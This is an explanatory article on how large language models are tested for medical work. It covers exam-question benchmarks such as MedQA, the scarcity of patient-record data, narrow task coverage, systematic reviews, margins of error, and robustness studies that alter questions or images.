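# Limits of testing large language models in medicine: scarce patient data and narrow task coverage

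## What a medical test of a language model consists of

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use those patterns to write replies to users. Most of the well-known ones, including the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose, meaning that their developers train them for many uses rather than specifically for medicine. Doctors, nurses, hospital administrators and patients still use them for medical work. To find out how well a model does such work, researchers usually run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers.

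Most published medical tests use exam-style questions, which have a known answer, are usually multiple choice, and come from a medical examination or are modeled on one. Few use real patient records; *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that put the share at 5%. Much of the reason is what a test needs before anyone can run it.

### What people ask the models to do

Bedi and colleagues listed 121 medical tasks with the help of 29 clinicians. Some are part of diagnosis and treatment, such as suggesting what might explain a set of symptoms, checking whether two drugs interact, and predicting which patients will return to hospital. Much of the list is paperwork. Clinicians write progress notes and operation reports and answer patients' messages. Other staff schedule appointments, process referrals and assign billing codes, and researchers look for patients who fit a trial.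 Task coverage is the share of these tasks that a set of tests examines, so tests that only ask about diagnosis have low coverage no matter how many questions they include.

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians at a growing number of institutions can chat with a language model inside the record system to ask about a patient's history, find an earlier visit or request a summary. Some researchers also test models as agents, programs that carry out steps themselves. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, these steps include retrieving patient data, ordering tests and prescribing medications.

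### The four parts of a test item

Whatever the job, a test item normally has an input (the material the model receives), a task (the instruction), a reference answer (a correct or good reply) and a marking rule (how to score the model's reply against the reference answer).

Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (2025) gives an example. The input is a paragraph about a 70-year-old man with badly controlled blood pressure, unstable results on a clotting test and a past bleed that required a transfusion. The task is to work out his HAS-BLED score, a points total that doctors use to estimate bleeding risk. The reference answer is 4. The marking rule is exact match, so a model that answers 3 gets no credit.

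Some of these parts take almost no effort to produce, and others are very hard to get. Turning an invented patient with chest pain into three different tests shows which are which.

### The patient as an exam question

> A 58-year-old man comes to the emergency department because of crushing chest pain that began 2 hours ago and spreads to his left arm. He has hypertension and type 2 diabetes and smokes a pack of cigarettes a day. Pulse is 94/min and blood pressure is 146/88 mm Hg. The lungs are clear. An electrocardiogram shows ST-segment elevation in leads II, III and aVF. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?
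>
> (A) Acute pericarditis
> (B) Aortic dissection
> (C) Myocardial infarction
> (D) Pulmonary embolism
> (E) Oesophageal spasm

The answer is C, a heart attack. The description of the man is a vignette, a short account of a patient written for teaching or testing. The man is invented, so nobody's permission is needed. The reference answer is one letter, so a computer can mark a thousand such items in seconds. MedQA, a widely used benchmark in the style of the US medical licensing examination, uses items of this form. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) describe the MedQA test set as 1,273 questions with four or five options each.

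Professional writers of such questions follow strict rules. NBME (2021), the American examining board whose staff work on the licensing examination, tells authors to put every relevant fact in the vignette and to present the facts in a fixed order: age and sex, place of care, symptoms and their duration, history, physical findings, and test results. The wrong options may be partly correct, but experts must agree on a single best answer. NCCPA, which certifies physician assistants in the United States, also tells authors in its *Checklist For Writing Multiple-Choice Questions* (2022) to leave out irrelevant information that may mislead and to avoid unfamiliar abbreviations. NBME also warns against following real cases too closely, because real patients often have atypical features that confuse test-takers.

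This is sensible advice for examining students, but it means the question writer has already done part of the doctor's job by finding the facts that matter and leaving out much of the rest. NBME allows some atypical features for advanced candidates and expects test-takers to do some sorting of relevant from irrelevant facts, but they never have to gather the facts themselves.

### What a patient record contains

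A patient record is the electronic file that a clinic or hospital keeps on a patient. It holds test results, orders, drug lists, billing codes and messages. It also holds free text, which researchers call clinical text, such as progress notes, discharge summaries and scan reports.

The exam question above has fewer than 100 words. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes already on file when adults arrived at the two emergency departments of an academic health system in Wisconsin. In 2022 the median was 359 notes and 58,662 words, and nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. Emergency departments may not be typical. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, found a median record of 4,285 words among all adult patients of a Philadelphia health system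 over six years, though the longest had more than six million.

Much of this text is repetition. Steinkamp and colleagues counted a word as duplicated if it fell within a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By that measure, half of the text in 104 million notes was duplicated. Clinicians copy because the software requires a new note for each visit or hospital day, few colleagues have time to read the old ones, and pasting keeps an important fact in view. But copying also preserves errors. Suppose a doctor switches the man with chest pain from one anti-clotting drug, ticagrelor, to another, clopidogrel, on the second day of his stay because ticagrelor makes him breathless. The notes for the third and fourth days, pasted from the first, still list ticagrelor.

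Clinical notes also contain abbreviations that can have more than one meaning. *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system* (Rajkomar, Loreaux and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a "45 yo m pt with chronic lbp who failed pt", where the first "pt" means patient and the second means physical therapy. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mental status or, according to the review *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives*, morphine sulfate. A nurse who writes "MS 4 mg IV, MS unchanged" about the man with chest pain means that he received morphine and remained alert.

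Records contradict themselves as well. *Data Quality–Driven Improvement in Health Care* recounts an analysis of patients with pancreatic cancer at a New York hospital, in which some patients had codes for both type 1 and type 2 diabetes in the same system. Allergies can be just as untidy: *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation* reports five cases in which a drug allergy appeared only in the free text of a note, and not in the allergy lists that trigger automatic warnings. Patients notice mistakes too. When one record system let them comment on their notes, about a third of the comments concerned errors, omissions or disagreements, according to *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*; one patient pointed out that the injured foot was the left, not the right. (People with a complaint are more likely to comment, so this is no estimate of how often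 notes are wrong.)

Some facts never reach the medical record. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared video recordings of 49 visits to American veterans' clinics with the clinicians' notes. The notes omitted most of the issues that patients had raised themselves. The sample is small, with 11 clinicians, but such omissions matter for testing because a model cannot retrieve information that is missing from the record.

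A record also contains many details that are irrelevant to the question. The man's file includes ten years of flu jabs, a sprained ankle and a dispute about a parking permit, but also one line in a chest X-ray report about a small shadow on the lung that needs a follow-up scan.

### The patient as a discharge summary

A cardiologist opens the man's blocked artery with a stent, and four days later the man goes home. Surgeons' and physicians' notes accumulate quickly during a hospital stay. The task now is to write his discharge summary, a document for his own doctor covering what happened, which drugs he should take and what still needs attention.

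The input is every note from the hospital stay, and perhaps older notes. In a sample of emergency patients with an earlier admission, selected notes from that admission averaged about 5,600 words, according to *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*. A test designer cannot easily invent such notes, which contain pasted drug lists and one important line about a shadow on a scan.

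The hospital doctor's own summary is the obvious reference answer, but it is unreliable. The doctor may have forgotten the shadow, or included something that the patient mentioned on the way out and that appears in no note. Bedi and colleagues found a similar problem in a set of radiology summaries, where some reference answers contained information that the model had never received. Competent doctors also write different summaries of the same stay, which is why Cahoon and colleagues argue for several reference answers per question.

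Marking is harder still. Exact match is useless, since no two summaries agree word for word. Software can count how many words a summary shares with the reference, but a summary that lists ticagrelor instead of clopidogrel as the man's current drug shares nearly all of them. A better method is to mark the answer against a rubric, a written list of points. For this patient, the rubric would include the heart attack, the stent, clopidogrel as the current drug and the follow-up scan. Clinicians can apply the rubric, at some expense. Many researchers instead use a model judge, which is a language model that marks another model's free-text answers, or a jury of several. In *MedHELM*, each of the jury's three judges scores an answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the final mark is the average of the nine scores.

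### The patient as a set of billing codes

Hospitals translate each stay into codes from ICD-10, an international classification of diseases, and send them to the insurer. For a simplified version of the man's stay, the hospital's coders file four codes: I21.11 for a heart attack from a blocked right coronary artery, I10 for high blood pressure, E11.9 for type 2 diabetes, and F17.210 for cigarette dependence.

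A model that reads the same notes returns five codes. Three are right. It has picked E10.9, type 1 diabetes, from an old entry that was wrong, and has added R07.9, unspecified chest pain, which coders leave out once they have a diagnosis that explains the pain. The usual marking rule for such lists is the F1 score, which penalises both wrong codes and missing ones:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missing)

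With three correct codes, two wrong ones and one missing (E11.9), the score is 6/9, or about 0.67. When there are many patients, researchers often total each of the three counts across all of them and apply the formula once, a variant called micro-F1.

A computer can mark this test almost as easily as the exam question, and the reference answer already exists because the hospital needed it to get paid. That answer may contain errors, and a model that codes correctly where the coders made a mistake will lose marks. The main obstacle is that the test needs real notes, as the discharge summary does.

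### Getting hold of records

Privacy law restricts who may see those notes. Before sharing them, a hospital usually de-identifies them by removing or replacing names, dates and other details that could reveal who the patient is. Some risk remains that somebody could work out the patient's identity from what is left, which is called re-identification. Hospitals therefore often require researchers to sign a data use agreement, a contract that states what researchers may do with the data and who they may share it with. Data are called gated if only approved people who have signed such an agreement can obtain them.

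Other hospitals keep a private test set, run the models themselves and publish only the scores. This also limits which models they can test. Stanford HAI chose the models for its early tests from those available inside Stanford Medicine's secure systems, because patient data could not be sent to public internet services. Researchers without access to patient data can use synthetic records, which are invented, usually by a model, to resemble real ones. Synthetic records may not reproduce the flaws of real ones, such as a pasted drug list that went out of date on the second day.

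### What can go wrong with a score

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. If every model picks C for the man with chest pain, that question no longer helps in choosing a model.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on text from the internet, where published questions circulate with their answers, so a correct answer may have been memorized. Cahoon and colleagues raise this problem with fixed sets of questions on patient records, so they regenerate their own set from newer records.

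Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, and Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) apply it to medical benchmarks in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. A model that picks C has recognised a textbook heart attack. Calling it ready to look after heart patients requires evidence that the question cannot provide, such as whether the model would catch the change of drug. A test can also lack construct validity because it samples too little of the ability, as in Alaa and colleagues' example of a depression questionnaire that concentrates on sleep and appetite and neglects low mood.

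### Scarce data and narrow coverage

Scarce patient data and narrow task coverage are separate limits. If a hospital built fifty tests from real patient records but all of them tested diagnosis, coverage would still be narrow. Some tasks can be tested without patient records. For example, a researcher can invent a patient's message and test how well a model answers it.

Scarce patient data helps keep task coverage narrow, because so many medical jobs consist of work on records. A model can't be tested on writing discharge summaries or medical coding without patient notes. Alaa and colleagues observe that hospitals are often reluctant to share data for fear of breaking privacy rules. Researchers outside those hospitals have to build tests from what they can get, which is often exam questions. Bedi and colleagues found no existing benchmark datasets for routine administrative jobs such as sorting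 referrals, so they made new ones with Stanford's hospital system and kept them private. Even if every hospital shared its records, exam questions would probably remain popular because they have agreed answers and cost almost nothing to mark.

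## Reviews that count what has been tested

Systematic reviews give a rough measure of how much exam questions dominate testing. In these reviews, researchers search databases of published papers using fixed terms, keep the studies that meet written criteria, and sort them by features such as task or type of data.

The 5% figure for tests on real patient data comes from *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, a 2025 review by Bedi, Liu and colleagues. They searched two databases for studies published between January 2022 and 19 February 2024, and kept 519 that tested at least one language model on a health care task. About 26 of these used data from real patient care. The others relied on material such as exam questions, vignettes and questions written by experts.

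The studies most often tested medical knowledge (44.5%), for example with licensing exam questions, followed by diagnosis (19.5%). Very few tested paperwork, with four studies (0.8%) on note-taking, three on referrals, and one each (0.2%) on billing codes and prescriptions.

Bedi and colleagues also recorded what each study measured. Almost all (95.4%) measured accuracy, but only 1.2%, or about six studies, measured calibration and uncertainty. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the diagnoses it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Knowing this would help a doctor decide which of a model's answers to double-check. Only 4.6% of studies covered practical matters such as speed and running costs.

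A much larger count followed in March 2026. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, used language models to help with the reviewing, because there were too many papers to work through by hand. They identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025, which divide as follows:

| Kind of test | Studies | Share |
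|---|---|---|
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 22.7% |
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40.3% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37.0% |

Only 19 of the studies with patient data (0.4% of all studies) were prospective randomized trials, which randomly assign people to work with or without the model and then track the results. The choice of models was also narrow, with OpenAI's making up 65.7% of those tested.

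### Whether the use of patient data has risen

The share of studies with patient data may well have risen over a year and a half, but the two figures, 5% and 22.7%, don't prove it. Both review periods begin in January 2022, so Chen and colleagues covered all the months that Bedi and colleagues did. Some, and possibly most, of the difference could come from how the two teams counted.

The two reviews had different rules about which studies to include. Bedi and colleagues covered health care in general and accepted preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Chen and colleagues covered clinical medicine and accepted only peer-reviewed work. Such rules can change the share of studies that use patient data, even when the testing itself hasn't changed. If 10 out of 100 studies use patient data and a stricter reviewer excludes 50 of the others, the share doubles from 10% to 20%.

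Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as real patient data. If researchers test a model on a published case report, or on a question that a real patient posted in an online forum, one reviewer might count that as real patient data and another might not.

A review's results can depend heavily on its choice of categories. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) sorted 247 studies, found in a search in January 2025, and put 57.9% of them under accuracy, compared with 95.4% in the earlier review by Bedi and colleagues. The gap surely reflects the categories rather than a loss of interest in accuracy within a year. Matsuoka and colleagues took theirs from Japanese government guidelines on AI in business, and their coding rules placed the words "concise" and "comprehensive" under fairness and inclusiveness. That category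 covered 37.7% of studies, whereas Bedi and colleagues found fairness, bias or toxicity in 15.8%.

Sometimes a review's categories make comparison impossible. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) selected 78 studies published up to April 2026 and classed 67% as "benchmark/retrospective only". This category combines exam questions with old patient charts, so readers can't calculate the share of studies that used patient data.

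The method of coding also matters. Bedi and colleagues had three reviewers categorize studies with the help of keyword searches, while Chen and colleagues had help from language models. Either method can misclassify a paper that describes its data vaguely, as many do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, had two people independently extract details from 187 eye care studies. They found real patient data in 45 studies (24.1%), but could not tell where the data came from in another 48 (25.7%). The true share could therefore be between 24.1% and 49.7%, and a reviewer who treats an unclear description as a "no" will report the lower figure.

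The ophthalmology studies were narrow in other ways. Nearly half tested answers to medical queries, and 41 used standardized exams, but only three dealt with triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Eye doctors depend on photographs and scans, yet only 19 studies gave a model images, and four studies tested a model in a real clinic.

To show a trend, one team would have to apply the same rules to studies from every year and report the share that used patient data in each, ideally without the coders knowing when a study came out. An easier check would be to re-sort the 519 studies from Bedi and colleagues using Chen and colleagues' definitions. If about 5% still qualified as patient-data studies, the share must have risen later, but if 20% did, most of the apparent rise would come from the change in definitions.

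The number of studies using patient data has almost certainly grown, because the whole field has. Of the 761 studies from which Matsuoka and colleagues extracted data, 160 appeared in 2023 and 557 in 2024. Even if the share using patient data stayed the same, the number of such studies would have more than tripled in a year.

### Whether models do worse in practice than in exams

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) sorts 39 medical benchmarks into 21 tests of knowledge, 15 tests of practice and 3 hybrids. It reports that leading models score 84–90% on the knowledge tests and 45–69% on the practice tests, and puts the gap at 39 to 45 percentage points.

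The figures are weak evidence for this idea, though it is plausible because the writer of an exam question has already picked out the relevant facts. The gap of 39 to 45 points comes from subtracting the lowest practice score, 45%, from exam scores of 84% and 90%. Subtracting the highest practice score, 69%, gives a gap of 15 to 21 points.

The low score of 45% comes from DiagnosisArena, a set of 1,113 difficult cases from leading medical journals. Gong and colleagues themselves note that practising physicians average 20% on these cases, less than half the model's score, which makes this an odd example of models falling short in practice.

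The exam scores are doubtful too. In a more detailed comparison, Gong and colleagues list best scores of roughly 61% to 79% on four multiple-choice exam benchmarks, well below their headline range of 84–90%. The lower part of the 61–79% range overlaps with the practice scores. The best MedQA score in the comparison is GPT-4's 78.6%, but their introduction cites a MedQA score of 96% for a later model, o1-preview.

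The main problem is that the scores measure different things, as four of their examples show:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | What the score measures | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Choose an answer to an exam question | Correct answers | GPT-4 | 78.6% |
| DiagnosisArena | Name the diagnosis in a difficult case | Correct first diagnoses | o3-mini | 45.8% |
| MedAgentBench | Carry out tasks in a virtual record system | Tasks completed | Claude 3.5 | 69.7% |
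| HealthBench | Reply in a conversation about health | Rubric score | o3 | 60% |

A correct reply can lose marks on HealthBench for leaving out something on the rubric, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of the replies were wrong. Because each row has a different model, nobody can tell how much of any difference between rows comes from the task and how much from the model.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are not directly comparable, and they rate their certainty in comparisons across benchmarks as low. Their claim that the gap is "definitive evidence" that exam-based tests are misleading is therefore much too strong.

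The review's selection of benchmarks may also be unreliable. Its search of PubMed, one of the main databases of medical research, returned only four records, while its search of Embase, a similar database, returned 3,834. That suggests a mistake in the search terms. The review also classed a set of questions from the Swedish medical licensing exam as a test of practice.

A fair comparison would give the same model the same cases in both forms and mark the answers by the same rule. Johri and colleagues, whom Gong and colleagues cite, came closer to this. They compared diagnosis from written vignettes with diagnosis through a dialogue with the patient, and accuracy fell from 82% to 62.7%. This drop is about half the size of the headline gap, but it is better evidence that exam-style tests overstate models' ability.

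Averaging scores across studies causes similar problems even within one specialty and one task. Zhang and colleagues pooled 28 results on diagnosing eye disease and got an average accuracy of 59.4%. They estimated that 94.5% of the variation in the results came from real differences between the studies rather than from chance. GPT-3.5 scored higher than its successor, GPT-4, in the pooled results, but it is probably not better at diagnosis, since the studies that tested it may have used easier cases.

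### What a small test can show

At least a quarter of the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed had samples of fewer than 30. With so few cases, luck has a large effect on the score. The usual formula for the margin of error of a percentage, at the 95% confidence level, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of cases. If a model gets 24 of 30 cases right, p is 0.8, and the calculation is:

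1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.143

The margin is about 14 percentage points in either direction, so the model's accuracy on cases of this kind could plausibly be from 66% to 94%. With 300 cases and the same score, the margin falls to about 4.5 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so ten times as many cases cut it only to about a third.

Comparing two scores is even harder. If a model gets 80% on 30 cases and a group of doctors gets 70% on 30 others, the margin of error for the ten-point difference is about 22 points, so the test can't show which is better. Giving both the same cases usually helps, because then neither can have an easier set.

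For small tests, even these margins tend to be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests in which they knew the model's true accuracy and checked how often the formula's 95% range contained it. With 100 questions, the range contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when a model answers every question correctly. For a score of 30 out of 30, it gives a margin of zero, which implies that the model never makes a mistake.

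Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods for small samples, including the Wilson interval, which is available in standard statistics software. For a score of 24 out of 30, this interval is 63% to 90%. For 30 out of 30, it is 89% to 100%, so a model with a perfect score on 30 cases could still get about one case in ten wrong.

Both methods assume that the cases are independent, but tests on patient records often violate this. Ten questions about the man with chest pain are not equivalent to one question about each of ten patients, because a model that misses his switch from ticagrelor to clopidogrel may get several answers wrong for the same reason. A standard correction exists for such clusters, but Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gave unreliable ranges when samples were small.

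Models can also give different answers to the same question, which adds randomness to the results. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review of 31 studies, reports that most asked each question only once. No formula can make up for an unrepresentative set of patients. Three hundred records from one heart clinic give a fairly precise estimate for that clinic, but may be a poor guide to how the model would do in a village practice.

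### What a count of studies leaves out

In a simple count, every study has the same weight. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* is a randomized trial that enrolled 9,691 patients in Kenya. It came out too late for Chen and colleagues to include, but in an updated count it would add one to the total, the same as a test of ChatGPT on 20 patient charts.

Studies that use real patient data can still be weak. In the infectious disease review, most studies with patient data were retrospective, meaning that researchers used records of care that had already ended. This makes it easy to select unrepresentative patients. For example, researchers who keep only patients with a confirmed diagnosis and complete notes will leave out many of the people whom doctors find hardest to diagnose.

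Reviewers also miss tests that nobody publishes. A hospital that compares a model's billing codes with those of its own coders before buying the software has little reason to write a paper about it, and the company selling the software may prefer not to publish poor results. This probably affects administrative work most, since hospitals can treat such checks as part of a purchase rather than research. The single published study of billing codes is therefore weak evidence of how often hospitals have tested models on coding. Matsuoka and colleagues are similarly cautious about finding only two studies that measured privacy protection and none that measured security. They describe this as a gap in reporting, not proof that the models perform badly.

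The shares also don't reflect how much each task matters. Only one of the 519 studies covered prescriptions, which looks like serious neglect because doctors write them often and a wrong dose can kill. But spreading studies evenly over MedHELM's 121 tasks would make little sense, because a badly scheduled appointment usually does less harm than a missed heart attack. How much testing a task needs depends on how often people use models for it, how likely they are to catch the errors, and what happens when they don't. It also depends on what researchers already know. After more than 200 studies of medical knowledge, another one would probably add less than a second study of prescriptions.

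## Tests built from examination questions

Exam questions became the usual way to test medical models mainly because they are convenient. The patients are invented, and a computer can mark a model's answers against the agreed ones. Many of the questions are public, so anyone can download thousands of them and send them to any company's model.

The tests are also cheap to run. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) asked twelve models 3,076 questions each for $60.60 in total. An hour of an American doctor's time would probably cost more, and a doctor could mark only a handful of discharge summaries in that hour.

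Public questions let other researchers repeat a test and add newer models. Tests on private hospital data don't allow this, which is partly why Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) assembled the 30 benchmarks in *Medmarks* entirely from open material. They point out that outsiders can't reproduce most of MedHELM because it relies largely on private data.

Exams also make it easy to compare models with people, whereas a discharge summary has no agreed pass mark. On MedQA, the human pass mark is 60%, and Nananukul and Kejriwal use 87% as the score of human experts.

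Even multiple-choice marking can go wrong. In early trials, Warner and colleagues' program rejected correct answers when a model ignored the format instructions. GPT-5.1, for example, sometimes wrote a paragraph instead of a brief answer. The final version accepts a letter, the full text of an option, or both.

### The main question sets

MedQA's questions usually describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis, a cause or the next step in treatment. In one of them, a 65-year-old man with high blood pressure has a heart murmur, and the options include a stiff left ventricle and a widened aortic root. (The question could have used a proofreader, since it asks for the most likely cause "of this physical examination".)

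MedMCQA is much larger, with more than 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Most test a single fact, such as which ultrasound finding is most strongly associated with an abnormal number of chromosomes. Its creators keep the answers to the official test questions secret and score models only through a leaderboard. This protects the test but is less convenient, so Nananukul and Kejriwal used 1,000 questions from another part of the set, whose answers are public.

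PubMedQA tests reading more than memory. The model receives the abstract of a published study and answers a research question with yes, no or maybe. One question is whether double balloon enteroscopy, a way of examining the small bowel, is safe and effective outside specialist centres.

MultiMedQA is a set of seven datasets that Singhal and colleagues at Google collected in 2022. It contains MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical parts of MMLU, a general benchmark of exam questions. The other three datasets contain questions from the public, including 3,375 health questions that people often type into search engines. Questions in these three datasets need written answers, which clinicians and laypeople rated for accuracy, possible harm and other qualities. All seven datasets are in English, and none uses patient records.

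### The rise in scores

In December 2022, Singhal and colleagues reported that Google's Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA, more than 17 points above the previous best. GPT-4 reached 86.1% within months, according to *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023). *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) lists 90.2% for GPT-4 with more elaborate prompts, and 91.1% for Google's Med-Gemini, which could search the web. OpenAI's o1-preview then scored 96%, according to Gong and colleagues.

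The highest recent score is 97.4%, which Google's Gemini achieved on US licensing-exam questions in a *Nature Medicine* study. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes the study, and TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* identifies the version as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers used different prompts and sometimes gave the models extra tools.

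Nananukul and Kejriwal ran fourteen models under the same conditions in September 2026. The table sets their results beside older scores:

| Benchmark | Flan-PaLM, 2022 | GPT-4, 2023 | Weakest model, 2026 | Best model, 2026 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.6% | 86.1% | 67.5% | 94.7% | 87% |
| MedMCQA | 57.6% | 73.7% | 58.4% | 83.8% | 90% |
| PubMedQA | 79.0% | 81.2% | 74.8% | 81.6% | 78% |

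The top three models on MedQA score close to the maximum and within three questions of each other, so the test gives no reason to prefer one of them to another. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each answered 1,205 of the 1,273 questions correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 1,202.

Some of the remaining mistakes may be in the answer key. Twelve of the models missed the same 107 questions across the study's four benchmarks, and Warner and colleagues say that some new models can correct poor reference answers. A model would have to repeat any errors in the key to score 100%.

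PubMedQA seems to be saturated, although Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that only the licensing-exam questions are. They reason that the gains over earlier models are concentrated there, but scores can also stop rising because a benchmark is saturated. The best PubMedQA score has risen by less than three points since 2022. Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model that came last on every other benchmark in the study, scored 77.8% on it, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 76.0%. PubMedQA no longer separates strong models from weak ones, perhaps because experts disagree about when an abstract justifies "yes" and when "maybe".

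Some exam questions are harder. The 61 models that Warner and colleagues tested averaged about 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, though many of those models were small and the newest models would probably do much better. Harder questions can separate models' scores again for a while, but they still test medical knowledge and not the ability to do paperwork.

### Replacing the correct answer

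Researchers investigate what a high score depends on by changing the questions in ways that shouldn't matter to someone who understands them. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". In the question about the man with chest pain, that phrase would replace the heart attack as option C, and a careful reader would still pick C after rejecting the other four diagnoses.

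A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. All six models did worse on these than on the originals:

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
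| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

These figures come from the paper's table. But the paper's text gives drops of 33.8 points for Claude, 36.8 for Gemini and 26.5 for GPT-4o, so it is unclear which of the three models lost the most.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons would keep its score, because the medicine in the question hasn't changed. But the alteration also makes the question harder, because a model that is unsure can no longer just pick the diagnosis that fits best. It has to decide that the best remaining diagnosis isn't good enough, which a student might find difficult too. No doctors or students took the altered test, so the size of the drop can't show that models reason worse than people do.

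The differences between the models are more informative, since they all faced the same questions. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost the fewest marks, and both are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. This suggests that better reasoning reduces the weakness, but the test had only 68 questions, so DeepSeek-R1's true drop could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points. Warner and colleagues found less encouraging evidence when they let OpenAI's gpt-oss models reason for longer. Scores rose on all but two benchmarks, and one of those two was MedHALT-NOTA, a set of none-of-the-others questions.

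In *MultifacetEval*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could use the same fact in different kinds of question. They rewrote 800 MedQA questions as true-or-false statements, as questions with several correct options, and as proposed answers for the model to check and correct. In one case GPT-3.5 picked the right option but then called it false when it was presented as a statement.

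Zhou and colleagues report that models had mastered far less than their usual scores implied. Part of this gap comes from their marking rule. They counted a fact as mastered only if the model got every version of the question right, and each MedQA question had nine versions. A model that answered 95% of the versions correctly, with random mistakes, would be counted as mastering only about 63% of the facts (0.95^9). GPT-3.5's contradiction is a real failure, but the model is now very old.

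### Removing and swapping images

Many medical questions come with a scan or photograph. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), the preprint of a paper that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, reports tests in which researchers removed the images from questions from two medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). GPT-5's score fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions and from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM ones.

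The small drop for JAMA reflects the questions more than GPT-5's abilities. Three clinicians rated each benchmark in the study and judged that most of the JAMA questions could be answered from the text alone. A good score on them is therefore poor evidence that a model can read images.

The researchers also picked out NEJM questions that should be impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% of them right without it, when random guessing among five options would give 20%. Medical knowledge could raise a guesser's score above 20%, since the text may mention the patient's age or symptoms and some diseases are more common than others. But when the researchers replaced all four wrong options with other plausible ones, GPT-5's score without images fell to exactly 20%, so the original wrong options must have contained clues. The questions may have been in GPT-5's training data,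 or it may have inferred from a group of related diagnoses which one the question writer had started from.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced each question's image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. These drops are hard to interpret because the text of each question stayed the same. If the text describes symptoms of the original disease, it contradicts the new image, and a doctor might reasonably trust the patient's history over a single picture. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review of experiments that alter a model's input, warns that such tests can be clinically unrealistic.

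The models failed more clearly in their explanations. In a manual check, the researchers found correct answers with false justifications, including descriptions of features that were not in the image. Such errors could easily mislead someone who relies on the explanation to check the answer. The exam score doesn't reflect these errors because it counts only the chosen option.

### Altered questions and newer models

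Companies have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. The best evidence on newer models comes from Nananukul and Kejriwal, who removed the answer options and asked twelve models to write their own answers. They used questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets (a set of practice questions for the US licensing exam). Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost about 24 points or more, and the largest drops, 40.0 and 37.6 points, were for two versions of MedGemma, which Google built for medicine.

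Claude Sonnet 5 served as the model judge, and an independent expert agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts in a sample. Bad marking therefore probably explains little of the drop. Lucky guesses explain a little more. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest, its score is:

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

For a score of 82.3%, k is 76.4%, so removing the lucky guesses would cost about 6 points of the 31.

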